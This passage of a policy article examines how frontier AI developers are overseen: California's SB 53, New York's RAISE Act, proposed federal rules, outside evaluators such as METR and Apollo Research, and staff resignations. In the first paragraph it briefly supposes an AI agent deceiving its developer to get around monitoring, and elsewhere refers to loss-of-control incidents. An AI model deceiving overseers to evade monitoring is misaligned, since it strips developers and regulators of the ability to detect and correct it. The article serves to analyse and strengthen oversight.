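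California covers internal use more directly. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state, though not to the victim, within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so the Medicare breach probably wouldn't have qualified. An agent that deceived its developer to get around monitoring would count only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

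SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework, explain in it how they use outside assessors, and follow it, but it doesn't require an outside audit. A voluntary promise to use outside assessors therefore has some legal force, since the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change.

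New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, but it doesn't require an outside audit either. OpenAI took 28 times as long to notify Australia. However, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Anthropic's January break-in went unnoticed until August, so such a deadline wouldn't have revealed it sooner. Deadlines work best together with inspections, which give companies a reason to look for incidents.

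Federal law may change this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden so much state law that he didn't think it clearly better than no bill. Another proposal, in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, is modeled on nuclear regulation. The United States gave a regulator the authority to inspect reactors and see companies' confidential information without waiting for a meltdown. Inspectors with that authority wouldn't need an AI company's invitation, and they could return after a report the company disliked.

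### Is voluntary access better than nothing?

The best argument for voluntary access is how quickly it has grown. For a review published in October 2025, METR relied on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. A year later, six of its people had access comparable to an employee's. Legislatures rarely move that fast, and when they write rules, they will need inspectors who know what to ask for. Publicity also has some effect. According to NPR, METR's finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research led to calls for new regulation.

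Gyges argues that METR isn't independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that calling METR a meaningful check looks like an attempt to avoid real oversight. That motive is hard to prove, but calling METR a check could reduce oversight even without it, because politicians may think that a company with inspectors already inside doesn't need more.

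Financial independence is easier to achieve than other kinds. Transluce isn't accepting payment for its pilot, and Anthropic wants evaluators who neither own shares in the company nor depend on it financially. Goodfire's financial independence is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and he thinks its assignment looks a lot like contract work.

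But even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company for access. Several companies shared their best internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with them shaped the exercise. So far, METR hasn't lost access because of its criticism. Anthropic gave it employee-like access after the critical review in May. The harder test would come if METR found a good reason to stop a valuable project, because the company would then have to choose between the project and its reputation.

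Evaluators on these terms help with noticing and understanding, but leave deciding and acting to the company. A government could change that without giving evaluators a veto. For example, when evaluators report a serious danger, it could require the company to suspend internal use of the model until a regulator has heard both sides. The company could then no longer choose to keep using the model while the evidence is disputed. Evaluators would be under more pressure to stay silent, so they would need protection from losing their access.

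Employees can refuse to cooperate, which Fisher considers one of the oldest restraints on power. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that public attention to AI risk then surged. By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left OpenAI, calling its culture "broken". The company replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged staff who prioritise safety to leave the leading companies.

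Resigning can raise an alarm, but each person can do it only once, and the company loses someone who might have objected next time. If everyone took Bengio's advice, the companies might struggle to hire, or they might carry on with staff who worried less. A safety team also can't do much if its managers decide to reorganize it. OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023 to assess catastrophic risks, and moved the team's first head to other work in July 2024.

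Outside evaluators could let employees be heard without resigning. An engineer with a suspicious result could show it to someone from METR or Apollo Research and go back to work. California's law already protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, but the authorities have no staff inside the companies. Under Apollo's current terms, however, an engineer who wasn't on the approved list couldn't have that conversation without OpenAI knowing.
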